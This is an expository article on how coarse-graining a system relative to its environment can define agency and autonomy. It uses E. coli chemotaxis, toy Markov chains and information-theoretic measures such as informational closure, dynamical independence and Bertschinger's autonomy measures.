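# Coarse-graining a system relative to its environment as a way of defining its agency or autonomy

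## What coarse-graining is and why a definition of agency needs it

Coarse-graining means grouping a system's detailed states into fewer classes and keeping only which class the system is in. Physicists do this when they report the temperature of a gas and leave out the velocities of its molecules. An agent is roughly a thing that acts on its surroundings toward a goal. In theoretical biology, artificial life research and the general theory of agents, coarse-graining raises a further problem because whether something counts as an agent can depend on how finely it is described, and every system can be described in many ways. One family of proposals is to choose among these descriptions based on how the described system behaves in its actual environment.

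The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims toward sugars and amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis that biologists describe at several levels. At the molecular level, receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant and pass a signal along a chain of proteins. *Developing Stochastic Models for Spatial Inference* describes the last step, in which the phosphorylated form of a protein named CheY binds to the motors of the cell's flagella (its whip-like propellers) and makes them more likely to switch from counter-clockwise to clockwise rotation.

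At the level of the cell, the bacterium runs and tumbles. A run is a nearly straight swim of about a second, and a tumble is a reorientation of about a tenth of a second (*Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*). The cell is too small to compare the sugar at its two ends. Instead, it compares concentrations along a run, and the run lasts longer if they are rising (Endres, 2026, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*). Described like this, the bacterium has a direction of travel and something to travel toward.

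*Chemotactic smoothing of collective migration* (Bhattacharjee, Amchin and colleagues, 2022) models a colony of *E. coli* using a density of bacteria and a concentration of nutrient, with no individual cells. In the experiments, dense populations printed into a transparent gel ate the nutrient around them and followed the resulting gradient outward in a front about 300 µm wide. Fronts that began wavy straightened out, in one experiment with a characteristic time of two and a half hours, and the model reproduced this smoothing. *Death & Chemotaxis* reports that such fronts can also outrun the viruses that prey on the bacteria.

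A definition of agency has to say at which of these levels of description there is an agent. The molecular description includes every physical event but has no term for "toward the sugar". Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, chooses the level of the cell, arguing that bacteria need to be treated as agents, "not as a mere collection of colliding particles". Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Life*, point out that some theories allow a society, a person and the cells in that person's body to be agents at the same time. To say which descriptions count, a definition needs an exact notion of a description.

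### A map from microstates to macrostates

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) gives the standard definition of a coarse-graining as a function φ that assigns every microstate X to a macrostate M = φ(X). A microstate describes the system in full detail.

If we write 0 for a motor that turns counter-clockwise and 1 for one that turns clockwise, a cell with three flagella has eight microstates. According to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*, the cell runs when all its motors turn counter-clockwise and tumbles if any of them turns clockwise.

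| Microstates | Number of clockwise motors | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | run |
| 001, 010, 100 | 1 | tumble |
| 011, 101, 110 | 2 | tumble |
| 111 | 3 | tumble |

Counting the clockwise motors gives four macrostates, and recording only the movement gives two. The count is finer because it determines the movement, whereas "tumble" is compatible with more than one count. Some coarse-grainings can't be ranked this way. For example, recording only the first motor's direction also gives two macrostates, but it is neither finer nor coarser than "run or tumble". The eight microstates can be grouped in 4,140 ways, most of which are useless.

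The cell cannot switch from running to tumbling unless some motor reverses, but a motor can reverse without changing the macrostate, as when 011 becomes 001. Philosophers describe this one-way dependence by saying that the macrostate supervenes on the microstate.

### Boundary, grain and timescale

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where we draw the boundary between the system, S, and its environment, E, as well as on the grain we choose. The sugar gradient is clearly part of a single swimming cell's environment, but it is less clearly part of the colony's, because the cells produce the gradient by eating and it travels with them. *Life in a tight spot* (Bravo, Dhar and colleagues, 2026), a review of bacteria in soil, describes a similar loop in which cells secrete polymers that alter the fluid they swim through. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues,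 2025) raises the same difficulty for engineered systems, using the example of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. We can draw the boundary around the whole network, or around only its last few layers and count the rest as environment, and this choice can change even basic quantities such as the program's optimal policy.

The remaining choice is the timescale. Over one second, a bacterium has a heading. Random collisions can turn it by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds, and over longer times, with no gradient present, its path is a random walk. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives a diffusion constant near 5 × 10⁻⁶ cm² per second. At that value, a cell that swims 1.8 mm in a minute typically ends up only about 0.4 mm from where it began. A gradient biases the walk slightly, but this shows only over many runs. So a timescale short enough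 for the cell to have a heading is too short to show its progress toward the sugar.

The data do not specify any of these choices. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) propose to discover biological individuals by calculation, but they concede that few of these choices can be known in advance, and that the regularities they look for will probably not appear over very short or very long times. They hope that a good boundary and a good timescale will support each other once the calculation is under way.

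### Measuring information with coins

Many of the proposals state their criteria in bits. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over the possible values s and p(s) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. A cell that alternates between runs of 1 second and tumbles of 0.1 seconds spends ten elevenths of its time running, so its movement at a random moment has an entropy of 0.44 bits.

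Mutual information measures how many bits one variable tells about another:

I(S;E) = H(S) + H(E) − H(S,E)

where H(S,E) is the entropy of the pair. Toss one fair coin and lay a second beside it with the same face up. Each has 1 bit of entropy and so does the pair, which leaves 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit of mutual information. If one tosses both coins separately, the pair has 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

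Conditional mutual information, I(S';S|E), measures how much knowing S improves the prediction of S', the system's state one step later, when E is already known. If S and E are the two matching coins and S' repeats S, then S predicts S' perfectly and I(S';S) is 1 bit. But E predicts S' equally well, so I(S';S|E) is zero. If S and E are instead tossed separately and S' is heads exactly when they differ (the XOR rule), neither S nor E alone gives any information about S', yet I(S';S|E) is 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues use XOR as their standard case of a system and an environment that determine the future only jointly. "How well a system predicts its own future" is therefore ambiguous until one says whether the environment is already known.

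Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) applied such measures to *E. coli* itself in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*. They derived how much behaviourally relevant information the arriving molecules could supply, measured how much the signalling pathway of single cells encodes, and found that the pathway encodes two orders of magnitude less. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) argues that this need not make the cell a poor navigator, because noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel in the average drift. Endres can therefore represent the whole internal signalling response by one constant in the formula for the drift. However, the argument assumes weak gradients and independent noise, and in the simulations of Mattingly's group an ideal cell that used all the available information drifted a few times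 faster. The argument does support the idea that a coarse-grained description of the drift can omit noise that greatly affects a single run.

High mutual information between two variables does not show that one influences the other. The two matching coins share a full bit of mutual information, but turning one over does not change the other. Turning the coin over is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside, leaving the other mechanisms alone, and observing what follows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues intervened on their model in this way. The front still smoothed when they set the cells' random diffusion to zero, but not when they set chemotaxis to zero.

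One can also intervene on macrostates. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) observe that it is easy to raise the temperature of a glass of water and almost impossible to set the momentum of one of its molecules. But an intervention on a macrostate can be ambiguous. A bacterium with three flagella can be made to tumble in seven ways, so "make it tumble" is well defined only to the extent that all seven have the same consequences at the chosen level of description.

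### How an environment can fix a description

The environment can do this in several ways, and the proposals differ in which one they rely on.

The environment can determine which macrostates of the system are predictable. In open liquid, a running cell moves about 30 µm forward in a second, so "run" and "tumble" are good macrostates to keep. They work much less well in fine soil. Bravo and colleagues report that a cell in pores not much larger than its body gets stuck for as long as 10 seconds, then hops about one pore's length and gets stuck again. By their formula, pores of 2 µm and traps of 10 seconds give an effective diffusivity of 0.4 µm² per second, compared with their rough figure of 900 in open liquid. "Trapped" and "hopping" are better macrostates for predicting where such a cell will be, even though only its surroundings have changed. Several proposals turn this into a requirement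 of closure. A description is closed if, given the system's present state in that description, nothing left out of it helps predict the next state.

Alternatively, the system's needs determine which differences in its environment count. A bacterium's environment can contain any number of sugar concentrations that a chemist could distinguish, but they fall into rough classes by their effect on the cell. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, note that the sugars and amino acids that normally attract the cell repel it at concentrations high enough to upset its osmotic balance or acidity. Here the coarse-graining groups states of the environment, E, by how they affect the system's ability to keep itself going.

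Outside constraints can also determine which processes belong to the system. A constraint channels a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes, as a pipe channels water. Barandiaran compares two cases. When a thin layer of liquid is heated from below, rolling currents known as Bénard cells appear, and they vanish as soon as the heating stops. The liquid organises the pattern, but the heating comes from outside and the pattern has no control over it. In a simple model of a protocell, a precursor of living cells, a loop of reactions produces the molecules of its own membrane, and the membrane regulates how much food reaches the reactions. This mutual dependence is a reason to count the membrane as part of the protocell, but there is no such reason to count the hot plate as part of the Bénard cells.

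### Relative to an environment and relative to an observer

The right description of a system therefore depends on something outside it. This differs from the thesis that agency depends on the observer, a version of which Abel and colleagues defend. They start from a common list of conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior commitment whose choice is arbitrary, and they call the whole set of commitments a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be understood as having the goal of doing so. Dismissing that goal as meaningless requires a further principle, such as that talk of goals should help to explain something. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides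 a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

A property that is relative to an environment at first seems to escape this objection. An object weighs less on the Moon, for example, regardless of anyone's interests or opinions. Similarly, moving a bacterium from water into silt changes which macrostates predict its movements, and whether the cell is stuck doesn't depend on who is observing it. But the observer still plays some part, because someone has to supply the candidate variables and the timescale before the environment can determine which description is better. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge a gap here.

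Authors also disagree about how far a theory should try to remove the observer. Horibe and Suzuki want to separate the macroscopic variables that a system generates by its own mechanisms from those that an observer imposes. They use the Braitenberg vehicle, a toy machine whose sensors drive its wheels directly, as a cautionary example. It seems to seek things, but on their account the purpose exists only in the observer's model. Baltieri and Suzuki (2025), in *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents*, prefer the less committed question of when a system behaves as if it were an agent.

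### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy is the degree to which a system's future is determined by itself and not by its environment. Agency is autonomy together with action on the environment toward some goal or norm. A clock in a sealed case is highly autonomous, since its present reading determines its next one almost regardless of what happens outside, but it is not an agent because it has no goal or norm to act toward. Barandiaran's example of something that lacks agency is a tornado, which keeps its form for a time and has large effects on its surroundings, but cannot act to preserve itself when the weather changes. A cell that propels itself toward food does act on the conditions of its own survival.

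Researchers disagree about what a system needs beyond autonomy to count as an agent. For Barandiaran, a minimal agent needs only to be a self-maintaining system that modulates its exchanges with the environment by norms set by its own survival, so a protocell whose membrane regulates intake and waste is already a candidate. Horibe and Suzuki also require the system to compress information about its own state and use the result to steer itself. They therefore reject the Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, because its arms move the valve by direct mechanical coupling. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires anticipation. It defines agency as "endogenous anticipatory modulation of organism-environment coupling", and defines autonomy and goal-directedness separately. It does so partly to answer an objection it takes from DiFrisco and Gawne, that biological agency is an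 empty label if nothing distinguishes it from ordinary mechanism or self-stabilisation. Under its definitions, a cell could maintain itself, and be organised toward doing so, but not be an agent if it only reacted to what had already happened.

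## When a coarse-grained system follows its own rules in a given environment

Whether a macrostate predicts its own next value depends on which details it lumps together. Suppose that at each step, one randomly chosen motor of the bacterium with three flagella reverses with probability 1/2. A cell in state 001 starts to run with probability 1/6, since its one clockwise motor must reverse. A cell in state 011 cannot start to run in one step, because two motors would have to reverse. "Tumble" covers both states, so "run or tumble" doesn't follow a rule of its own, and looking at the motors would improve a prediction of the next movement. The count of clockwise motors does follow its own rule. From 001, 010 and 100 alike, it falls to 0 with probability 1/6, rises to 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays at 1.

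### Lumpability and informational closure

The motors in this example form a Markov chain, which is a process whose present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. A coarse-graining of a Markov chain is lumpable if all microstates in the same class have the same probability of moving into any given class. In symbols, for any microstates x and y in one class, and for every class B,

Σ p(x'|x) = Σ p(x'|y)

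where both sums run over the microstates x' in B. Rosas and colleagues give the example of the Ehrenfest model, a gas whose molecules hop one at a time between two connected chambers. The number of molecules in each chamber is lumpable, and the three motors are in effect an Ehrenfest gas of three molecules. Someone who wants to control the later numbers gains nothing by placing individual molecules. Such cases are exceptional, because most coarse-grainings of a Markov chain are not lumpable.

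Informational closure expresses the same idea in bits. The leak from discarded detail is

I(M';X|M) = H(M'|M) − H(M'|X)

where H(M'|M) is the uncertainty about the next macrostate that remains once the present one is known. The description is closed if the leak is zero. In the example, the count of clockwise motors has no leak and "run or tumble" has a leak of 0.08 bits per step. For a chain that keeps visiting all its states, without a fixed cycle, and has settled into steady statistics, lumpability and a zero leak are the same condition.

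### The same grain in two environments

Now let the microstate be two bits, a and b, and let the environment set a third bit, e. At each step

a' = a XOR (b AND e) and b' = b

If e is always 0, then b AND e is 0 and a keeps its value, so a description that keeps a and discards b is closed. If e is always 1, a flips at every step when b is 1 and never flips when b is 0. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the present value of a does not help predict the next one, and a predictor needs one further bit, the value of b. The system has the same parts and update rule in both cases, so whether the grain "a alone" is closed depends on the environment.

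The environment can also directly make a prediction fail, even when the coarse-graining is not at fault. The table therefore lists the leak from b, I(a';b|a,e), separately from the environment's leak, I(a';e|a,b).

| e | b | Leak from b | Leak from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | fair coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| always 1 | fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| new coin toss at each step | always 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
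| new coin toss at each step | fair coin | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

When b is always 1 and e is random, the description omits nothing inside the system that matters, but the next value of a depends on an outside coin. Describing the system more finely would not help. One would have to watch the environment. (The leak from the environment reappears as the non-closure term, nC, in a measure of autonomy.)

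When both b and e are random, the two leaks add up to 1 bit, although b and e together supply only 0.81 bits about a'. The sum is too large because both leaks include the information that is available only from knowing b and e together. Whichever variable is learned first supplies 0.31 bits, and the other then adds 0.5, so there is no unique way to divide the unpredictability between the grain and the environment.

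These figures assume that the predictor sees only the present value of a. Because b never changes, a predictor that also remembers a's previous value can often infer b. If e is 1 and a has just flipped, b must be 1. When e is always 1, a's history reduces the leak to zero. If the system set b by a fair coin toss at each step, the leak would stay at 1 bit however long the history. Whether the macrostate counts as closed therefore depends on whether the test uses only its present value or its whole past.

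### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, use the whole past, and they include the environment explicitly. A macroscopic variable is dynamically independent of the microscopic system if the system's history adds nothing to the prediction of the variable's next value, given the variable's own history and the environment's. The measure of any departure from this is a conditional transfer entropy:

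T(X→M|E) = I(M';X⁻|M⁻,E⁻)

where the minus sign marks a history up to and including the present. In the case where b is always 1 and e is random, this quantity is zero, even though e decides what a does next. Dynamical independence given an environment thus tests only the grain. It doesn't test whether the system is independent of its environment.

The idea goes back to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), which suggested finding good macroscopic variables by minimising the predictive information that flows into them from the microscopic ones. Barnett and Seth turned this into a search over all linear coarse-grainings of a linear system. Their worked example has nine variables in three groups, {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Variables influence each other within a group, and the only links between groups run from 1 to 5 and from 4 to 8. They ran the search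 from 100 random starting points for each number of dimensions from one to eight. They found exact dynamical independence only at two dimensions, corresponding to {1, 2}, and at six, corresponding to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which are the only sets of variables that receive no influence from the rest. They also found a nearly independent coarse-graining at five dimensions.

Barnett and Seth expect approximate independence to be the usual case, since many complex systems have no exactly independent macroscopic variable. They therefore propose looking for the smallest leak at each scale and reporting its size. This seems reasonable for organisms, where exact closure is unlikely, but someone must then decide how small a leak has to be.

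The example also leaves the environment empty and takes the system's boundary as given, so it does not show how the best grain changes with the environment. According to *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), the framework had until then been applied only to linear systems. With e fixed at 1 and b tossed afresh, a linear test would miss the leak in the two-bit system, because the XOR rule leaves b uncorrelated with the next value of a.

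### Informational, causal and computational closure

A macrostate's future may be predictable from its own past even if the macrostate has no simple relation to how the level below works. Anil Seth told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description is not enough to define an emergent phenomenon, and that one also wants to say something about how the levels are related. Rosas and colleagues address this by comparing the simplest predictive models of the two levels.

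To build such a model, one takes all the possible histories of a process and groups together those that give the same probabilities for every future. These groups are called causal states. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine. One can also group the microscopic histories by what they predict about the macroscopic future alone, which gives the υ-machine of the macroscopic process. The three kinds of closure are then:

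- Informational closure: the microscopic history adds nothing to what the macroscopic history already predicts about the macroscopic future.
- Causal closure: the ε-machine and the υ-machine of the macroscopic process are equivalent, so every microscopic difference that matters to its future is visible at the macroscopic level.
- Computational closure: the macroscopic ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the microscopic ε-machine, so one can obtain the theory of the upper level by coarsening the theory of the lower one.

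Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also proved that both imply computational closure if the macrostate is a function of the present microstate. Without this condition, a macrostate can be informationally closed but not computationally closed, for example when it equals the microstate of one step ago.

A chain with four states shows that the converse fails. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The coarse-graining groups 1 and 2 as A, and 3 and 4 as B. If the chain starts in a random state, the letters are distributed like tosses of a fair coin. The ε-machine of this sequence has a single state, which is a coarse-graining of any machine, so the description is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the current state can predict the next letter with certainty, so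 the leak is one bit. The letters also form a Markov chain, so the example contradicts Barnett and Seth's remark that any Markovian coarse-graining is dynamically independent.

Informational closure is more robust than computational closure because it depends mostly on the transition probabilities between causal states, whereas computational closure also depends on how often the system occupies each state. A disturbance that only pushes the four-state chain away from its usual statistics can therefore break its computational closure. Switching e from 0 to 1 is a more drastic change because it alters the transition probabilities.

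These definitions do not include an outside input as a separate variable. To apply them to the two-bit system, one must either hold e fixed, which gives a different Markov chain for each value, or count e as part of the microstate. They are also hard to apply to data from large systems, whose ε-machines are difficult to estimate, although some algorithms search for exactly or approximately lumpable groupings.

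Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the microscopic description includes everything relevant. Otherwise it supports only claims about prediction. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) go further and argue that no measure computed from data can establish causation between levels. They add that nobody can change a macrostate without also changing the microstate. The point about intervention is a good objection to the claim that the macrostate has causal power beyond that of its parts. It is less damaging to using closure to choose a grain, which requires only that all the ways of setting a macrostate have the same macroscopic consequences.

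### Effective information as a rival criterion

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a different test in 2013. It compares levels of description by how well the present state determines the next, rather than by whether the details improve a macrostate's predictions. The effective information of a description is the mutual information between its present and next states when someone sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. A coarse-graining counts as emergent if it has more effective information than the microscopic description.

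A coarse-grained system can follow its own rules because grouping states can remove noise. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) motivates coarse-graining by noting that strong noise makes it hard to reconstruct an informative mechanism from microstates. Averaging over the noise can make the mechanism clearer, even though the coarse description distinguishes fewer states.

The two criteria can disagree in either direction. In the two-bit system with e at 0, bit a is closed but has 1 bit of effective information, while the full microstate has 2. With e at 1, the effective information of a drops to zero while that of the microstate stays at 2 bits, because each microstate still leads to exactly one successor and no two lead to the same one. Hoel's criterion therefore selects the microscopic description in both environments, even though closure selects a when e is 0.

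For a disagreement the other way, take another chain with four states:

- States 2 and 3 lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.
- State 1 does the same nine times in ten, and otherwise leads to 4.
- State 4 stays where it is nine times in ten, and otherwise leads to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 raises the effective information from 0.58 to 0.66 bits, so the grouping is an improvement by Hoel's criterion. But the grouping is not closed, because only state 1 can leave the group in a single step. Knowing the microstate would therefore improve predictions of the next group by 0.04 bits on average.

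Barnett and Seth object that many systems with continuous states have no uniform distribution to draw from. Even where one exists, they consider it artificial, because a system left to itself need not visit its states equally often. This is a serious problem for a definition relative to an environment, because the environment helps determine which states occur. Random interventions can still expose mechanisms that never show up in a system's usual behaviour, which makes them useful for learning how the system is organised. Closure is the better criterion for deciding which description suffices in the system's actual environment. Horibe and Suzuki use effective information to check a system's compression of its own states, and dynamical independence and computational closure to check whether the resulting macrostates follow a rule that does not reduce to microscopic details.

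### Closed systems that are not agents

Closure is easy to achieve in uninteresting ways. Putting every microstate into one class gives a closed description that never changes. In the two-bit system with e at 0, all 15 possible groupings of the four microstates are closed because the system's state never changes. Pure noise is also closed, since no hidden detail helps to predict it. Barnett and Seth decline to call a dynamically independent variable autonomous because it could be random, and a random variable does not determine its own future.

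Computational closure helps filter out such cases. Pure noise and a description with only one class both have ε-machines with a single state, so Rosas and colleagues classify them as computationally trivial. But conserved quantities can pass this filter. In the cellular automaton rule 150, run on a ring of cells, each cell becomes 1 at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. The total number of 1s therefore stays odd or stays even. This parity is a closed macrostate that stores one bit, but the bit's only effect on the macrostate is to keep it the same.

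Closed systems with richer behaviour need not be agents either. For the clock in its sealed case, the position of the hands predicts their next position without any information about the atoms in the gears. A planet's position and velocity, together with those of the sun, predict its orbit without a map of its rocks. Both descriptions are useful and nearly closed, but the clock does nothing to keep itself wound, and the planet does nothing to preserve its orbit. Closure is a condition on prediction, so a system can meet it without having a goal or acting on its surroundings.

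An agent must also respond to its environment, unlike a clock in a sealed case. A bacterium that swims toward sugar has to change its behaviour when the concentration changes, so its next state should depend on what is outside it. We can reasonably want a description of the cell with little or no leak from molecular detail, but it needs some leak from the environment. Otherwise, given the cell's present state, new changes in the sugar would not affect what it did next.

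## Measuring how much of a system's future comes from itself

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed two measures, in bits, of how much a system contributes to its own next state. They proposed two because a system and its environment often carry the same information about the system's future, and it is then unclear whether to attribute the contribution to the system or the environment.

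### Crediting the environment first or the system first

The system S and the environment E together provide I(S';S,E) bits about the system's next state S'. By the chain rule of information theory, this total equals the information from one of them plus whatever the other then adds. We can take them in either order:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S)

I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E)

Three of these terms serve as measures:

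- A* = I(S';S) credits the system first. It counts everything that the system's present state predicts about its next one, including what the environment would have predicted too.
- nC = I(S';E|S), for non-closure, is what the environment then adds. If it is zero, the system is closed with respect to its environment, much as a macrostate can be closed with respect to the details it leaves out.
- A = I(S';S|E) credits the environment first. It counts only what the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment's.

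Both lines have the same total, so

A* + nC = A + I(S';E)

and therefore

A* − A = I(S';E) − nC

Krakauer and colleagues call the difference A* − A "non-trivial informational closure". A clock in a sealed case is trivially closed because its environment carries no information about its next state, so both terms on the right are zero. The difference is positive only if the environment carries information about the system's next state and the system already contains at least part of that information.

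This looks like a minimal form of modelling, because a system that can anticipate what its environment will do to it has something like a model of that environment, whatever the system is made of. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, trace this suggestion to earlier work by Bertschinger's group. They examine it in a single Markov chain that combines a source of random data with a statistical learner's running estimate, a case where a model is certainly present.

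### Four one-bit systems

Let S and E each be a fair coin. The coins are independent except in the third row, where E always shows the same face as S.

| What the system does | A* | A | nC | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the XOR of itself and the environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Persists, and the environment mirrors it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Persists beside an unrelated environment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

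By both measures, the copying system has no autonomy and the system that persists beside an unrelated coin has one bit. The measures differ in the other two rows.

These are the two coin examples used earlier for conditional mutual information. In the XOR case, A and nC are both 1 although there is only one bit to predict, so they are not shares of a total. In the mirrored case, the bit counts as coming from the system under A* and from the environment under A.

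Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system cannot influence its environment and the two have no XOR-like joint effects. They recommend A* when the system fully controls its environment, because the environment's state then results from the system's own state. Most organisms lie between these extremes.

Krakauer and colleagues suggest A* − A as a measure for colonies and other communities. It works better for communities that carry a lot of redundant information about their surroundings than for those with synergistic relationships to them. Krakauer and colleagues expect the difference to be high when an individual and its environment have complex synergistic relationships, but for XOR, their own standard example of synergy, it is −1, the lowest value a one-bit system can have.

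### The same system at three grains

Now suppose the system has two bits, a and b. Bit a keeps its value, and bit b copies the environment, E. The values of a, b and E are independent fair coin flips.

| Description | A | nC | A as a share of I(S';S,E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same system is fully autonomous, half autonomous or not autonomous at all, depending on the grain. A is 1 with or without b, so A alone gives no reason to discard b. In general, if the environment's description stays the same, coarse-graining the system can lower A and A* but never raise them, since a macrostate carries no information that its microstate lacks. Maximising A therefore never gives a reason to prefer a coarser description, and that reason has to come from nC or from the share in the last column.

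But nC can mislead when the system is coarse-grained. Suppose two clocks, one the system and the other its environment, each have four positions and run in step without affecting each other. If we record the system's full position, we can predict its next position exactly from it, and nC is zero. If we record only which half of the dial the hand is in, the next half is equally likely to be either one, but we can predict it exactly from the other clock's full position. A* drops from 2 bits to 0, and nC rises from 0 to 1. These values suggest that the environment influences the system, but nC rose only because we discarded a detail that the environment also contains. Without the second clock, nC would be zero, and the missing bit would appear only as a leak from the discarded position.

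### Memory and the environment's past

Bertschinger and colleagues condition A on the environment's history as well as its present state. With m earlier steps included, the measure is

Aₘ = I(S';S|E,E₋₁,…,E₋ₘ)

where E₋₁ is the environment's state one step ago. The choice of m matters for any system with a memory. Take a register that stores the environment's last ten coin tosses and at each step adds the newest and drops the oldest. If we know only the present toss, the register's next state contains nine other tosses that we don't know, so A is 9 bits. Every earlier toss that we include removes one bit, and with nine of them A is zero. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, a short research summary, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems, and the register gives one reason to expect it.

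We can also write A as a difference between two uncertainties:

A = H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E)

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains the first term as non-heteronomy, the degree to which the environment does not determine the system. The second term removes whatever the system does not determine either. A system that tosses its own coin at each step has one bit of non-heteronomy but no autonomy, because its present state doesn't determine the next toss. Barnett and Seth were reluctant to call a dynamically independent variable autonomous because it might be random, and the second term deals with that objection.

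A excludes new randomness, but random events inside the system still count toward it if the system stores their results. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, objects that if the history length m is large enough, A may capture only noise from the system's own parts, because everything the system has learned would be attributed to the environment. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings, so a measure of autonomy may sometimes discount memory but should not ignore it altogether. This is a good reason to choose m according to the kind of independence being measured, since a small m tests for independence from what is happening now and a large m from everything that has ever happened to the system.

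### Why correlation cannot show who is in control

Suppose that S and E always show the same face, and that over many runs the face is heads half the time but never changes within a run. At least three mechanisms would produce these data:

- The system keeps its value and the environment copies it.
- The environment keeps its value and the system copies it.
- Both keep their values, and something gave them the same one at the start.

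In all three cases A* is 1 bit, and A and nC are zero. Longer records would not help tell the cases apart, because the mechanisms produce identical records. Turning the system's coin over would distinguish the second case, where the coin turns back at the next step, from the first and third, where it stays turned.

Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measures for systems whose causal connections are known. To calculate A*, one sets the system's state from outside, choosing each state as often as it normally occurs, and computes how much knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one. The result is 1 bit in the first and third cases and zero in the second.

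The difference matters for any agent that moves, because its movements change what it encounters next. Suppose an agent walks back and forth along a track of four squares, turning round at each end. Let S be its direction and E the square it occupies. The agent keeps its direction on the two middle squares, and the track determines its direction at the ends, so A is 2/3 of a bit. If we also condition on the agent's previous square, A falls to zero, because two successive squares determine the direction. The environment's history is a record of the agent's own steps, so conditioning on it removes the agent's contribution from A. If we instead set the direction by a coin toss and observe what follows, A is again 2/3 of a bit.

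Even this treatment cannot divide joint effects between the system and its environment. In the XOR system, flipping either S or E always flips S'. Because S and E play symmetrical roles, knowing the full mechanism gives us no basis for dividing the bit between them. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases one cannot attribute causation to the system or the environment alone.

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, separate joint effects from the rest with a technique called partial information decomposition. It divides I(S';S,E) into four parts: information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, shared information that either of them provides, and synergistic information that only the two together provide. Then:

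A = unique to the system + synergistic

A* = unique to the system + shared

A* − A = shared − synergistic

In each of the four one-bit systems, all the information about the system's future falls into a single part. The copying system's bit is unique to the environment, the XOR bit is synergistic, the mirrored bit is shared, and the bit that persists beside an unrelated coin is unique to the system. In less simple cases, the size of each part depends on how one calculates it, and there is no agreed method.

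Ingel and colleagues suspect that the system's unique information is a better measure of autonomy than A, since autonomy seems to be about what only the system can supply, but they leave the matter open. There is a strong reason to keep the synergistic part. If a cell approaches sugar when starved and ignores it when fed, much of the information about its next move is available only to someone who knows about both the sugar and the cell's condition. A measure without the synergistic part would count little of the behaviour that makes the cell look like an agent. The decomposition also doesn't settle the question of control, because all three mechanisms behind the matching coins give one bit of shared information.

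### Gliders and self-producing membranes

Besides simple automata and an agent moving in space, Bertschinger and colleagues evaluated their measure on two systems that do not consist of a fixed set of parts. One is the glider in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells live or die according to the number of living neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that goes through four shapes and then reappears one cell further along a diagonal. If S records only the current shape and the rest of the grid is empty, each shape determines the next, so A and A* are both 2 bits and nC is zero. The measures give the same kind of result for a clock in a sealed case.

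The calculation depends on S moving with the glider. If S is a fixed block of cells, the glider enters and leaves it, so predicting the block's next state requires knowing the cells around it. nC is then positive, even though the cells and the rule are the same. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* addresses this problem by starting with a set of entities, which are patterns extended in space and time. Under its definition, an entity acts only when the environment's state leaves the entity's next state uncertain. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) also uses the Game of Life to illustrate information measures of self-determination and of what it calls under-determination.

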